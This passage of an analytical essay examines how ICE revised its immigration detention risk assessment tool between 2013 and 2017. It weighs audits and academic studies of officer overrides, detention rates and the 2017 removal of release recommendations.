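ICE also softened the tool's rules for some people with removal orders. The first version recommended detention without bond for anyone who had returned after a deportation. From January 2014, the tool referred returnees with a special vulnerability to the supervisor, unless their public safety risk was high. This helped people who had fled back to the United States from violence, because a supervisor could now release them without overriding the tool.

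In the memo announcing the changes, ICE told field offices it wanted to "place greater emphasis on aliens' criminal records" so that fewer people would get a low public safety score. It expected supervisors to override the tool less often as a result. It also expected to recommend release more often for people with community ties and no criminal history. Evans and Koulish conclude that officers' habits were shaping the measure of risk that was supposed to guide them.

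The memo is good evidence for that conclusion because ICE named agreement with its officers as an aim. But ICE also named its enforcement priorities, and the documents don't show how much each aim contributed to any particular change. The aim of agreement probably explains some of the lenient changes too. If supervisors were already releasing many people with families and clean records, a tool that copied supervisors would recommend releasing them. A critic who objects in principle to copying officers would therefore have to object to those lenient changes as well.

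### February 2015: date of entry replaces flight risk

ICE rewrote the RCA a second time to match new immigration enforcement priorities that President Obama announced in 2014. The priorities had three tiers, with people who had entered the country unlawfully after January 1, 2014 near the top. ICE's guide to the new scoring lists the usual recommendation for each group: detention without bond for suspected gang members and people with felonies, detention without bond or a referral for recent entrants, and release for people outside the priorities.

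Most of the changes were to the flight risk score. Unlawful entry after January 1, 2014 now added 14 points, and 9 points were enough for a high flight risk rating. Visa abuse added 7. ICE stopped counting earlier escapes from supervision. It also stopped counting a lawyer, work authorization or a pending application for an immigration benefit in the person's favor. Family and a stable home still lowered the score, but by only 1 point each. According to Evans and Koulish, ties could now take off at most 6 points, so a recent unlawful entrant needed all of them to get below 9.

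The results have little to do with the chance that someone will flee. For example, a woman who crossed the border in March 2014 and lives with her husband, a US citizen, would score 12 and be rated a high flight risk. A man who has been in the country since 2008 and ignored an order to leave in 2012 would score 1 for the order and be rated a low flight risk. Under the first version, his order and his failure to obey it would have added 6 points, enough to make his rating high, while her marriage would have made hers medium.

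The earlier scores measured community ties directly, which weakens one possible argument for the 14 points, that recent arrivals have had less time to form such ties. Evans and Koulish also cite court data in which the vast majority of newly arrived asylum seekers attended their first hearing, although attending a first hearing is easier than obeying an order to leave. The cutoff date was also fixed, so in October 2016 a person who had crossed in January 2014 still received the 14 points after more than two and a half years in the country.

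An agency may decide to concentrate on recent arrivals, but ICE called the result flight risk. A supervisor who didn't open the individual factors couldn't tell that "high" was based on a date of entry. Evans and Koulish add a legal objection, which they describe as preliminary: the Supreme Court has accepted civil immigration detention as a way to prevent danger or flight, and a date of entry measures neither.

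ICE changed the public safety score less. It created a "lowest" severity level, worth no points, for minor traffic offenses, which mattered in states that refused driver's licenses to people without legal status. It also made drug distribution and weapons offenses special factors worth 7 points. ICE cut the score for suspected gang membership to 5 points in 2014, then raised it to 9, and suspected membership by itself now led to a recommendation of detention without bond. Officers could apply that label loosely. In one training example, a man has gang tattoos but has distanced himself from the gang since his teens, and ICE instructs officers in the manual to score him as a member.

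The table shows five invented people under each of the three versions. The driver, the man in the second row and the woman in the third all entered the country before 2014.

| Person | First version | January 2014 | February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver: traffic charge, traffic conviction three years earlier, strong family ties | Release | Referral | Release |
| Drunk driving arrest, recent traffic conviction, relatives nearby | Referral | Detain without bond | Referral |
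| No criminal record, relatives nearby, recent address | Referral | Release | Release |
| No criminal record, lives with a citizen husband at a recent address, crossed the border in March 2014 | Referral | Release | Referral |
| No criminal record, relatives nearby, in the country since 2008, ignored a removal order from 2012 | Detain without bond | Referral | Release |

None of the five got steadily harsher recommendations. Evans and Koulish describe the overall trend as increasingly strict, and the matrix supports this, since the number of combinations that led to detention without bond rose from none to two to five. But whether a person did better or worse depended on their record and date of entry. Counting how many people were in each position requires case records, which Evans and Koulish used in their next study.

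The end of bond recommendations resembles the hypothetical relabelling in the previous section. In February 2015 ICE changed the last two combinations that produced a bond recommendation to detention without bond. The guide attributes the rewrite to the new priorities, and Evans and Koulish cite no separate reason for dropping bond. ICE may have wanted fewer overrides here too, since supervisors had refused most of the tool's bond recommendations in 2012 and 2013, but that is speculation.

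In 2015, ICE required supervisors to get approval from the head of the field office before detaining someone solely for abusing a visa. The tool usually referred people who had abused a visa to a supervisor, even if they had no criminal record. Unlike the tool's new defaults, which added paperwork to releasing people, this rule added paperwork to detaining them.

### The inspector general's audit and ICE's reply

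The DHS Office of Inspector General published its audit in February 2015, the month of the second rewrite. The auditors did their fieldwork between April 2013 and April 2014, so they mostly saw the first version in use. They judged the tool slow and ineffective for deciding whom to release, and criticized ICE for not designing it so that its predictions would improve. For example, ICE headquarters did not check how many detained people later won permission to stay, or how many of those officers had rated as not vulnerable turned out to need special care.

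The auditors recommended that ICE set up performance measures for the tool's accuracy, efficiency and effectiveness. ICE agreed, but said it already had such measures. It tracked how often field offices completed the assessment, how often the tool gave each recommendation, how often supervisors made each decision, and the override rate. ICE cited the fall in the override rate from 21.9 to 7.6 percent as evidence of progress, and credited the fall to its own changes. It said the recommendations now fit its enforcement priorities better, defended the remaining overrides as a proper use of discretion, and asked the auditors to close the matter.

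They kept it open and asked ICE for documents on the analysis it had described. They objected that ICE was measuring little more than agreement with its officers, and suggested measuring whether the tool gave officers better information or saved them time.

The auditors had the stronger argument. ICE's defense of overrides is sound, but it makes a falling override rate weaker evidence of accuracy. If some overrides are desirable, ICE needed to know whether those were the ones that had disappeared. The public can't check, because the audit breaks down overrides by recommendation and decision for 2012 and 2013 but gives only the total rate for 2014.

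In the first period, refusals of bond that the tool had recommended made up 18.8 percent of all decisions, and all other overrides made up 3.0 percent. In 2014, overrides of every kind totaled 7.6 percent, so refusals of bond must have fallen by at least 11 percentage points, which accounts for most of the drop in overrides.

The changes for people with minor records can't explain much of the shift in the override rate. Supervisors had overridden only 519 recommendations of release in the first period, about 1 percent of all overrides. ICE could have turned every one of those recommendations into a referral and hardly affected the rate. The lower public safety thresholds help explain the rate only where they moved people out of the bond categories, though they may still have mattered a good deal to people like the driver.

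Refusals of bond could have fallen because supervisors granted bond more often when the tool recommended it, or because the tool recommended bond less often in the cases where they refused it. The rule changes support the second explanation. ICE cut the number of combinations that led to a bond recommendation from five to two in January 2014, and it had already removed people in expedited removal from the matrix by August 2013. That group had been the largest single cause of overrides, and it may have been large. Koulish and Evans (2021) report in *Punishing with Impunity* that almost 55 percent of people in ICE custody were in some kind of expedited process and had no date with an immigration judge, though that figure covers more than expedited removal.

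The August 2013 change also made detention automatic in expedited removal cases and let field offices skip supervisor approval. This would have lowered the override rate whether or not ICE kept counting these cases as decisions. If ICE counted them, each was recorded as agreement even though no supervisor had approved it. If ICE left them out, the calculation no longer included a group with many overrides.

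ICE's starting figure, 21.9 percent, is an imperfect baseline because it covers July 2012 to December 2013. That period includes several months after the August correction, and Koulish and Calvo found that officers were already disagreeing with the tool less by then. Without monthly figures, nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the correction for expedited removal, the January rewrite or officers getting used to the tool.

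Responsibility for monitoring such figures later lapsed. An inspector general audit found that the office in charge of the RCA process had disbanded in January 2017 and that ICE had not given the job to anyone else, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site.

### Why referrals fell

Evans and Koulish write that ICE reduced the categories in which it recommended release or bond and left those decisions to supervisors. Referrals to supervisors fell from 18.4 to 15.7 percent of cases, as the previous section noted, although the change they describe suggests an increase.

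Both statements can be true, because one is about kinds of case and the other is about numbers of people. In every version of the matrix, three of the nine combinations lead to a referral. In January 2014 ICE began referring people with a low public safety risk and a high flight risk, and began recommending release for those with a low public safety risk and a medium flight risk, whom it had previously referred. If the second group was larger, referrals would fall. Evans and Koulish's description fits bond, which ICE recommended for fewer and fewer combinations, but not release in 2014, when the number of combinations leading to release rose from one to two.

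The new thresholds moved some people out of referral and others into it. The tool had referred people with a medium flight risk and 9 to 11 public safety points, but now it recommended detaining them without bond. People like the driver went from release to referral, but there can't have been many of them, because the tool had so rarely recommended release.

Expedited removal may also explain part of the fall. Until 2013 the tool scored people in expedited removal like anyone else, so it must have referred some of them to supervisors. Afterward it recommended detention for all of them. The share of referrals was already declining during that year. It was 20 percent in February 2013, and the inspector general reported a lower share, 18.4 percent, for the whole period to December, even though that period includes the early months.

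The total can fall even when there are new referrals that matter to the people concerned. If a supervisor detained the driver in 2013, the file contained a recommendation to release him and a written reason for rejecting it. A year later, the supervisor could detain him on the same facts without giving a reason, and ICE would not count this as an override.

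## Officer records: who was overridden, and when

The scoring rules determine what the RCA recommends for a given set of facts. Case records show how many people those facts applied to and how ICE handled their cases. Koulish and Calvo used such records to study which recommendations officers objected to, and Koulish and Evans used them to study how often ICE detained people under each version of the tool.

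After the January 2014 rewrite, ICE detained a slightly larger share of people without bond nationally. In New York City the overall share stayed the same, but it fell for people rated a low public safety risk and rose for those rated high. The share detained without bond rose far more after the February 2015 rewrite, when ICE also changed whom it arrested.

### Objections to low and high ratings

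Koulish and Calvo measured dissent, which covers written objections by officers as well as supervisor overrides. They compared version 2.3 of the tool, which ICE used in the year after the November 2012 election, with version 6.3, which it used in the run-up to the 2016 election.

| Public safety rating | Dissent under version 2.3 | Dissent under version 6.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 32.6% | 20.3% |
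| High | 17.8% | 1.7% |

Officers objected more often to low ratings than to high ones, by about 15 percentage points under the first of these versions and nearly 19 under the second. Koulish and Calvo tried to estimate how much of that gap came from officers' attitudes using decomposition, a method economists developed to study pay gaps between groups of workers.

Koulish and Calvo first fit a model that predicts dissent in low-rated cases from other facts: the flight risk level, the office, its caseload and the number of days to the nearest presidential election. They fit the same model separately to high-rated cases, then calculate how much smaller the gap in dissent rates would be if both groups of cases had the same facts. Suppose officers object to 30 percent of low ratings and 10 percent of high ones, but would object to only 22 percent of the low ratings if those cases resembled the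 high-rated ones in every other respect. Differences in the facts then explain 8 points of the 20-point gap. The other 12 points come from officers reacting differently to the same facts, which Koulish and Calvo call "punitive bias."

They estimate that the remainder was 4.7 points under version 2.3 and 9.9 points under version 6.3. They conclude that officers' bias accounted for more of the gap in the later version.

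That conclusion is shaky because the remainder also includes the effect of anything the model leaves out, including the tool's recommendation. Under version 2.3, the tool usually recommended bond for people with a high public safety rating, and supervisors who objected mostly refused it. Many objections to high ratings were therefore harsher overrides, but the method subtracts them as if they were lenient. By version 6.3, the tool recommended detention without bond for a high rating. This was the harshest outcome, so any override had to be more lenient. Objections to high ratings fell to 1.7 percent, which widened the gap even if officers' attitudes stayed the same.

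Officers did lean toward detention. The inspector general found that 87 percent of overrides in 2012 and 2013 were harsher than the recommendation. This is simpler and better evidence than a direction inferred from a rating, because it uses the recorded direction of each override.

### Elections, caseloads and a union endorsement

Koulish and Calvo also found that the gap widened near elections. Under version 2.3, it was about 9 points wider on election day than at the average distance from the election, and under version 6.3 it was about 10 points wider.

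The two results look alike but have different weaknesses. After the 2012 election, officers may also have been getting used to a new tool. That can't explain 2016, when dissent rose as the election approached. But ICE offices were also getting busier in those months. An office's caseload and the number of days left before the election had a correlation of −0.85, so it is very hard to tell which one mattered.

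The findings on caseload are weaker still and don't support any firm conclusion about workload. Koulish and Calvo expected busy officers to object less, and officers who see many dangerous people to become harsher toward everyone else. Under version 2.3, a larger total caseload was associated with a narrower gap, by about 10 points at the average caseload. Under version 6.3, it was associated with a wider one, by about 12.5 points. Two of their other measures, an office's number of high flight risk cases and its number of low public safety risk cases, had a correlation of 0.998 under version 2.3, yet the model gave them opposite effects of nearly equal size.

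A sudden event is more informative. On Monday, September 26, 2016, the ICE officers' union announced its endorsement of Donald Trump. In the 44 days around the announcement, officers objected in 26 percent of cases with a low public safety rating. The rate was 43.5 percent the day after the announcement and 53.1 percent the day after that. ICE did not rewrite the tool that week, and the kind of person it arrested probably didn't change overnight. The usual weekly pattern doesn't explain the increase either, because objections tended to peak on Thursdays.

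The figures come from a small number of cases, about 115 low ratings a day. Koulish and Calvo also fitted a model to the same 44 days and estimated that the endorsement widened the gap by 4.6 points. But the model's average rate of dissent for low ratings is 7.4 percent, far below the 26 percent they report for the same period, and they don't explain the difference. The spike still suggests that officers sometimes used objections to express a political view. If so, an agency that adjusts its tool to reduce objections may be building that view into the tool.

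### Did objections make the rules harsher?

In the published version of their article (2021), Koulish and Calvo say that larger gaps between officers' objections to low ratings and to high ratings lead to more punitive scoring updates. Part of this is well documented, since ICE named agreement with its officers as an aim in the January 2014 memo.

The claim that a larger gap leads to a harsher update is an inference from the order of events. Koulish and Calvo use statistical models to explain why officers object, but they rely on historical and qualitative evidence to link those objections to new rules. ICE made only two major rewrites up to 2016, too few to show that the size of the gap mattered. The first was partly more lenient, and ICE tied the second to new enforcement priorities.

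A better test of whether objections drove the 2014 rewrite would compare individual offenses. If they did, the offenses that prompted the most overrides toward harsher decisions in 2013 should have gained the most points. Drunk driving, a leading cause of overrides, gained none, although the lower thresholds made its existing points count for more. One offense is not enough to settle the question, but all of them could be compared if ICE releases overrides by offense.

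### National decisions under each version

Koulish and Evans reduced 1,439,792 national records to 454,891 decisions to detain or release, which the table divides by the three main versions of the tool. The rows that begin with "Matrix" come from applying each version's decision matrix to people's risk levels. They don't account for mandatory detention, which led the tool to recommend detention without bond for many of the same people.

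| | July 2012 to December 2013 | January 2014 to February 2015 | February 2015 to October 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 170,437 | 124,543 | 159,911 |
| Low public safety risk | 39.7% | 21.0% | 18.7% |
| High public safety risk | 22.3% | 42.1% | 52.3% |
| Matrix leads to release | 1.2% | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| Matrix leads to referral | 27.4% | 31.3% | 31.6% |
| Matrix leads to bond | 71.4% | 32.2% | 0% |
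| Matrix leads to detention without bond | 0% | 28.0% | 64.1% |
| ICE detained without bond | 73.2% | 77.8% | 91.5% |
| ICE detained with bond | 16.4% | 14.2% | 2.7% |
| ICE released | 10.4% | 8.0% | 5.7% |

In January 2014 the matrix went from never recommending detention without bond to recommending it for 28 percent of people. Actual detention without bond rose by only 4.6 percentage points, while the override rate fell by about two-thirds. This is roughly what one would expect if ICE had mostly changed the tool to match what its supervisors were already doing. If the new rules caused the whole increase, they led to about 5,800 additional decisions to detain without bond over 13 months.

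Koulish and Evans are more critical of supervisors in this period. They write that the 2014 rules should have led to release in more than 17 percent of cases, and that officers thwarted this by releasing only 8 percent. But they appear to have swapped flight risk and public safety risk in reading their own table of risk levels. As labeled, the table implies release in 8.5 percent of cases, close to the share ICE released, though the people released were not necessarily the ones the tool recommended releasing.

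The same error makes the 2015 rules look milder than they were. Koulish and Evans calculate that the matrix should have produced detention without bond in 66,478 cases, but the corrected figure is 102,441. Supervisors detained 146,374 people without bond, still well above that, although mandatory detention accounts for some of the difference. Offers of bond almost disappeared after ICE removed bond from the tool's recommendations, even though supervisors could still grant it.

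Supervisors also detained many people without a recommendation to detain them. The tool referred most people with a special vulnerability to the supervisor, and ICE detained 57 percent of those whose criminal charges did not trigger mandatory detention. Some of them were probably in expedited removal. Koulish and Evans describe vulnerable people as almost as likely to be detained as anyone else, but their own counts contradict this. Among people without charges that triggered mandatory detention, ICE detained 93 percent of those with no recorded vulnerability.

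All these rates leave out a large group. The inspector general counted 228,095 decisions from July 2012 to December 2013, 57,658 more than Koulish and Evans have. Decisions to detain without bond make up 92 percent of the difference. Koulish and Evans discarded records that lacked risk levels, and officers did not have to complete the risk modules for people in expedited removal. Most of the missing cases are therefore probably expedited removals, and the national detention rate was higher than the rate in the table.

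The missing cases may also explain why the two sources differ on referrals. In ICE's figures, the share of cases referred to supervisors fell in 2014. In Koulish and Evans's records it hardly changed, going from 22.8 percent in the first period to 22.1 in the second and 22.3 in the third. If ICE's totals included a growing number of expedited removals, the share would have fallen even if the number of referrals from all other cases stayed the same.

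### New York City, 2013 to 2019

The New York records show detention rates by risk level. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, analyzed the decisions of ICE's New York City field office from 2013 to 2019, focusing on about 20,000 cases not marked as mandatory detention. The next table combines their figures for different flight risk levels. The three columns on public safety risk give the share of each group that ICE detained without bond.

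| Year | Decisions | Low public safety risk | Medium public safety risk | High public safety risk | Released, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5,159 | 59% | 60% | 62% | 19% |
| 2014 | 3,920 | 43% | 60% | 70% | 26% |
| 2015 | 1,926 | 78% | 91% | 94% | 6% |
| 2016 | 1,532 | 77% | 97% | 98% | 5% |
| 2017 | 2,994 | 95% | 98% | 99% | 2% |

In 2013 the public safety rating made almost no difference to whether the office detained someone without bond. A year later the detention rates for people with low and high ratings differed by 27 percentage points. The overall share held without bond stayed at 60 percent, and the office released more people because it offered bond less often. This matches the direction of the January 2014 rules, though releases fell nationally that year.

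Supervisors may have deferred to the new recommendations, releasing more people with clean records and detaining more with convictions. Or they may have decided cases as before, while the new scores sorted people more as supervisors already did. ICE was trying to change the scores in this way, and the change would produce the same gap between the ratings without affecting anyone's detention. The steady total fits the second explanation slightly better, but the increase in releases fits the first. Someone would have to score the same people under both sets of rules to decide between them.

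In 2013 the hypothetical driver from the first section was a low public safety risk and a low flight risk, and the New York office detained 44 percent of people with those ratings without bond. In 2014 his two traffic offenses made him a medium public safety risk with a low flight risk, and the office detained 57 percent of that group. He became more likely to be detained if supervisors deferred to the new rating, but if they judged him on his record as before, the change only affected which group he was counted in.

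Some of the people in these figures could not have been released whatever their score. The tool recommended detention without bond for half of the New York group in 2013, when it made no such recommendation in ordinary discretionary cases. The group must therefore still include many people in expedited removal, or others whose detention the tool treated as mandatory.

In 2015 detention without bond rose at every combination of risk levels. Changing the risk labels can't explain this, since moving people between groups doesn't change the overall rate. Changes in the tool's recommendations can't fully explain it either, because detention also rose where the recommendation stayed the same. Every version up to 2016 recommended release for ordinary cases with a low risk on both scales, but the share of that group held without bond rose from 35 percent in 2014 to 76 percent in 2015. The tool referred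 people with a medium public safety risk and a low flight risk to the supervisor throughout, and their rate rose from 57 to 91 percent.

Between February and May 2017, supervisors' override rate for people with a low public safety risk rose from about 15 percent to almost 40 percent. In June, ICE stopped the tool from recommending release. The rate then dropped, partly because supervisors no longer had any release recommendations to override. Koulish and Evans interpret this sequence as officers training the algorithm. But in February, Homeland Security Secretary John Kelly had instructed officers to treat all immigration violations alike, which could have caused both the rise in overrides and the June change.

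### Changes in arrests and enforcement policy

Detention rates can change when ICE arrests a different mix of people, even if the tool and the supervisors stay the same. Suppose an office detains 40 percent of people with clean records and 80 percent of people with convictions. If each group makes up half of its arrests, it detains 60 percent overall. If people with convictions become three quarters of its arrests, the rate rises to 70 percent.

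Analysts usually deal with this by comparing people at the same risk level. That doesn't work well for the RCA, because ICE changed what the levels meant in both 2014 and 2015. The national share of people rated a low public safety risk fell from 40 to 21 percent between the first two periods. Tighter thresholds would lower that share, and so would arresting more people with convictions.

The effect of policy is harder to separate from the effect of the tool. The February 2015 rewrite built Obama's new enforcement priorities into the scores, but officers also received those priorities directly. In New York the number of decisions halved that year, and the share of people with a high public safety risk rose from 31 to 58 percent. Many people whom supervisors would once have released were probably never arrested. Most of those arrested fell within the new priorities, and supervisors might have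 detained them under any version of the tool.

Changes in who is arrested sometimes strengthen the evidence. People with a low public safety risk rose from 15 percent of the New York caseload in 2016 to 29 percent in 2017. These figures describe the makeup of the caseload, although Koulish and Evans present them as a near doubling in the detention of low-risk people. The detention rate for that group rose from 77 to 95 percent. With more low-risk people coming in, releases should have increased, as a lawsuit quoted by The Intercept (2020) argued, but they fell from 5.5 to 2.4 percent. A shift toward more dangerous arrestees therefore can't explain the fall, though Kelly's instructions could still explain it.

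## The 2017 removal of the release recommendation as a natural experiment

In June 2017, ICE stopped the RCA from recommending release. The change happened overnight, which makes its effect easier to isolate. Yearly detention rates can't separate the tool's effect from those of arrests and enforcement policy when all three change within a few months. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (2025), the legal scholar David Hausman compared decisions just before and just after the June change. The share of people ICE released, either outright or on bond, fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent.

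The 2017 change provides the strongest evidence that people's chances of release depend on what the tool recommends. It provides only indirect evidence about the 2014 rewrite, because ICE made the two changes for different reasons and in different ways.

### What ICE changed, and why

The tool last recommended release on June 5, 2017. ICE had already removed bond from the tool's recommendations, so after that date it could only recommend detention without bond or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE also changed the flight risk scores and made the tool refer cases two-thirds less often. From then on, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

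The change became news a year later, after a Reuters investigation. The tool still referred some cases, although Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018) described it as always giving the same answer. An ICE spokesman said it could also still recommend bond, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. But *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), a sworn statement for people suing over detention in New York, reports no bond recommendations in the agency's own records of the 11,185 cases its New York office decided after February 13, 2015.

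In New York, ICE mostly replaced the release recommendation with a referral. In 2018 the tool referred 144 of the 163 people it rated low risk on both scales and recommended detention for the other 19. Under the 2015 rules, the tool would have recommended releasing the hypothetical driver from the first section. After the change, it would probably have referred him instead, provided the new flight scores still rated him low.

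DHS told reporters that it had removed the release recommendation to bring ICE's procedures into line with President Trump's executive order on border security. The statement doesn't mention overrides. ABA Journal noted that the executive order called for an end to "catch and release," the practice of letting people live in the community while their immigration cases are pending.

Koulish and Evans think the rise in overrides that spring mattered more. They also trace the policy to a different order, Executive Order 13768, and to the memos from Homeland Security Secretary John Kelly that followed it. The order and memos could have caused both the overrides and the new rules.

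The cut in referrals counts somewhat against the explanation that ICE changed the tool to reduce overrides. Nobody can override a referral, so an agency that only wanted fewer overrides had no reason to cut referrals. By replacing many of them with recommendations to detain, ICE gave supervisors more chances to disagree with the tool, though it may have expected few supervisors to do so.

### Comparing decisions on either side of a date

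Hausman's method is regression discontinuity in time. The researcher arranges the decisions by date and chooses a window around the change, for example three months on each side. The researcher then fits one line to the release rate before the change and another to the rate after it. Each line gives an estimate of the release rate on the day of the change, and the gap between the two estimates is the effect.

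Suppose the release rate falls steadily from 14 percent in early March to 10 percent in early June, then drops to 5 percent when the tool is changed and stays there until September. The average falls by 7 points, from 12 percent before the change to 5 percent after it, but some of that difference comes from the earlier decline. The method instead compares the two lines on the day of the change, when the first is at 10 percent and the second is at 5 percent, so it attributes only 5 points to the change.

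With a short window, the people on either side of the change are more likely to be alike, but there are fewer of them, so chance has more influence on the result. A long window includes more people, but a straight line may fit the longer period poorly.

The method also assumes that nothing else affecting release changed abruptly on the same day. Trump's orders and Kelly's memos don't necessarily violate this assumption, because they came months earlier. If officers were still responding to them gradually, the slope of the first line would reflect that. A separate order to field offices in the first week of June to stop releasing people would be a serious problem, because its effect would be mistaken for an effect of the tool. A sudden change in whom ICE arrested would cause the same problem.

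Researchers usually look for such a change by checking whether the people in the data differ before and after the date. This is harder than usual for the RCA because ICE's data has no demographic information and ICE changed the flight scores along with the recommendations. A jump in those scores could come from the new rules or from new kinds of arrest.

### New York in the months around the change

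Hausman's declaration covers 20,433 decisions by ICE's New York City office between January 2013 and September 2019. It gives totals by year and also totals split at June 5, 2017, so the figures for the two parts of 2017 can be calculated by subtraction. "Released" in this table includes people ICE granted bond, as it does in Hausman's article.

| New York City office | 2016 | January 1 to June 5, 2017 | June 6 to December 31, 2017 | 2018 |
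|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,524 | 1,003 | 1,966 | 3,288 |
| Released | 85 (5.6%) | 44 (4.4%) | 31 (1.6%) | 46 (1.4%) |
| Rated low risk on both scales | 113 (7%) | 155 (15%) | 89 (5%) | 163 (5%) |
| Released, among those rated low on both | 47 (42%) | 32 (21%) | 4 (4%) | 5 (3%) |

The declaration makes a broader comparison. Leaving bond aside, the office released about 16 percent of people up to June 5, 2017 and less than 2 percent afterward, but most of that fall happened in 2015. By early 2017 the release rate was already down to 4.4 percent, and it fell to 1.6 percent at the June change. That drop of nearly two-thirds is slightly larger than the one in Hausman's article, but it is based on only 75 releases.

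The bottom row shows that releases were already falling before the tool changed. The office released 42 percent of its lowest-risk people in 2016 but only 21 percent in the first five months of 2017, when the tool was still recommending release for nearly all of them. Some of the later fall to 4 percent might have happened without the change. If the decline was speeding up during May, a straight line fitted to the spring data would end too high, and the regression would overstate the effect of the change.

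New York's figures include many people with no legal chance of release. Koulish and Evans analyzed almost exactly the same records and treated them as discretionary cases, but according to Hausman, ICE had marked a large share of them as mandatory detention. In 2018 ICE held 3,242 people without bond, only 1,854 of them in cases it had not marked as mandatory. The 2017 change therefore had a larger effect, in percentage points, on people ICE could lawfully have released than on the whole caseload.

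### Why a small rise in overrides suggests deference

Hausman found that officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often after June 5, even though the tool was recommending detention in many more cases. This is better evidence that officers deferred to the tool than the fall in releases, which doesn't prove it by itself.

In an invented example, the tool assesses 1,000 people before the change. It recommends detention for 700, refers 240 and recommends release for 60. ICE releases 7 people from the first group, 70 from the second and 23 from the third, or 100 in all. After the change, the tool recommends detention for 920 people and refers the other 80. If officers judged everyone exactly as before, they would still release 100 people. Even if 30 of those were referrals, officers would override 70 of the 920 detention recommendations, or 7.6 percent, compared with 1 percent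 before.

After the 2017 removal, ICE officers released about half as many people as before, and their override rate hardly changed. Many people who would previously have had a reasonable chance of release now had a recommendation to detain, and officers mostly followed it.

Supervisors reinforced the change. The officers who ran the assessments became slightly more willing to order release against the tool's recommendation, but supervisors became more likely to overrule them. If supervisors had been judging only the facts of each case, one might have expected them to overrule officers less often, because the tool was now recommending detention for lower-risk people and an officer who disagreed with it would often have had a better argument than before.

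Deference in this sense doesn't require officers to trust the score. An officer may have followed the recommendation because it seemed accurate, because the new settings made clear what headquarters wanted, or to avoid writing a justification that a supervisor would probably reject. Hausman leans toward the second explanation and describes the episode as a policy change that ICE carried out through software. The article compares it with a New York City police rule that required officers to document street stops more fully, after which they made fewer stops and found contraband in a larger share of searches.

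Later records suggest that paperwork was not much of an obstacle to overriding the tool, at least by then. HSToday reports that in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining, or about 3.5 percent. Auditors examined 266 of those releases and found that officers and supervisors had not sufficiently justified 190 of them. Since officers could release someone without a full explanation, they must usually have had other reasons for following the tool.

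### Officers and judges

ICE officers follow the RCA's detention recommendations far more often than judges follow those of comparable tools. Hausman found that officers "virtually never" overrode a recommendation to detain, and knew of no criminal court where the same was true. In one criminal court study the article cites, judges overrode more than half of detention recommendations.

Judges' greater independence could account for much of this difference. A judge can release a defendant against a tool's recommendation without a superior's approval, while an ICE officer needs approval from a superior who answers to others who may have ordered the change to the tool. The law is another likely cause, because many of the RCA's detention recommendations are for people subject to mandatory detention, most of whom officers can't lawfully release.

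The hierarchy can't be the whole explanation, since research that Hausman cites finds that judges also respond to changed recommendations. But the hierarchy probably makes a change to the RCA more powerful than the same change to a court's tool. It also makes the change harder to interpret. When judges follow a new recommendation, the recommendation has probably persuaded them, but ICE officers might have changed their decisions in the same way if headquarters had sent a memo instead of changing the tool.

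The New York referrals are a reason to take that possibility seriously. In 2018 the office detained without bond at least 139 of the 144 people whom the tool rated low risk on both scales and referred to a supervisor. The tool hadn't recommended detaining them. Supervisors may have been applying an office policy against release, as the people suing over detention in New York alleged. They may also have become cautious once the tool stopped recommending release.

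### Why officers came to reject most release recommendations

Before June 2017, officers overrode the tool's release recommendations well over half the time, according to Hausman. In 2012 and 2013, they overrode only a third (519 of 1,558 cases).

Different definitions don't explain the gap, which widens when both counts treat bond the same way. In the older count, a supervisor who allows bond has overridden a release recommendation, while Hausman's article counts release on bond as a form of release. Dropping the 267 people with bond from the older count leaves 252 overrides, or 16 percent of release recommendations.

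More likely, officers rejected release recommendations more often over time. The tables in Hausman's declaration don't match individual recommendations with decisions, but they allow a minimum estimate of overrides for people in New York whom the tool rated low risk on both scales. In 2014, the tool recommended releasing 234 of them, and the office released 179 people in that group. Even if all 179 had a release recommendation, supervisors must have overridden the other 55. The table repeats this calculation for later periods. In these figures, only release without bond counts as following the recommendation.

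| Period | Release recommendations | Minimum overrides | Minimum override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 234 | 55 | 24% |
| 2015 | 79 | 50 | 63% |
| 2016 | 82 | 35 | 43% |
| January 1 to June 5, 2017 | 148 | 117 | 79% |

The rate fluctuated, but in the first five months of 2017 supervisors in New York rejected at least 79 percent of release recommendations. The tool was also making more of these recommendations, because ICE was arresting more people with minor records or none. Any average that gives weight to the last months before the change will therefore be much higher than the rate for 2012 and 2013. National practice may have differed from New York's, but a similar rise nationally would explain the difference between the two figures.

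The 2012 and 2013 release recommendations were also unusually easy to accept, because the first version of the tool made them only for the few people with strong family and community ties.

### Deference in one direction

Officers rejected most release recommendations but accepted nearly every detention recommendation, so they were not simply obeying the tool. Koulish and Evans emphasize the rejections, which they describe as subverting a reform meant to limit detention. They suggest that who applies the rules may matter more than how an agency writes them. Hausman emphasizes how closely officers followed the tool once it stopped recommending release.

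These accounts are compatible if officers leaned toward detention and the tool's recommendation mattered most when it also favored detention. In that case, removing a release recommendation would lead officers to detain some people they would otherwise have released, but adding one would free fewer people than a simple reading of the 2017 result implies. This is consistent with New York's experience in early 2017, when the tool recommended release for 148 people with low ratings on both scales and at most 31 of them were released without having to post bond.

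A release recommendation that supervisors usually reject can still affect decisions, because officers who favor release can cite it and supervisors who disagree must write down a reason.

### The change in flight scores

ICE changed the flight scores and the recommendations together, so Hausman could not measure their separate effects. If the new scores caused most of the combined effect, restoring the release recommendation alone would help few people, because few would still qualify for it.

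The New York figures suggest that the new scores affected a large number of people. Koulish and Evans's counts imply that 10 percent of people were rated a high flight risk in 2016, 53 percent in 2017 and 73 percent in 2018. If the share had stayed at 10 percent until June 5, 2017 and then jumped to 73 percent, it would have averaged 52 percent over the year. A gradual rise in arrests of recent border crossers might produce a similar average, so the match is suggestive at best.

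The share of people rated low on both scales fell from 15 percent in the first five months of 2017 to 5 percent in the rest of the year. Criminal records can't easily explain this drop, because the share of people with a low public safety risk was rising. ICE must have been giving more people higher flight risk ratings, either because it had changed the scores or because it was arresting different people.

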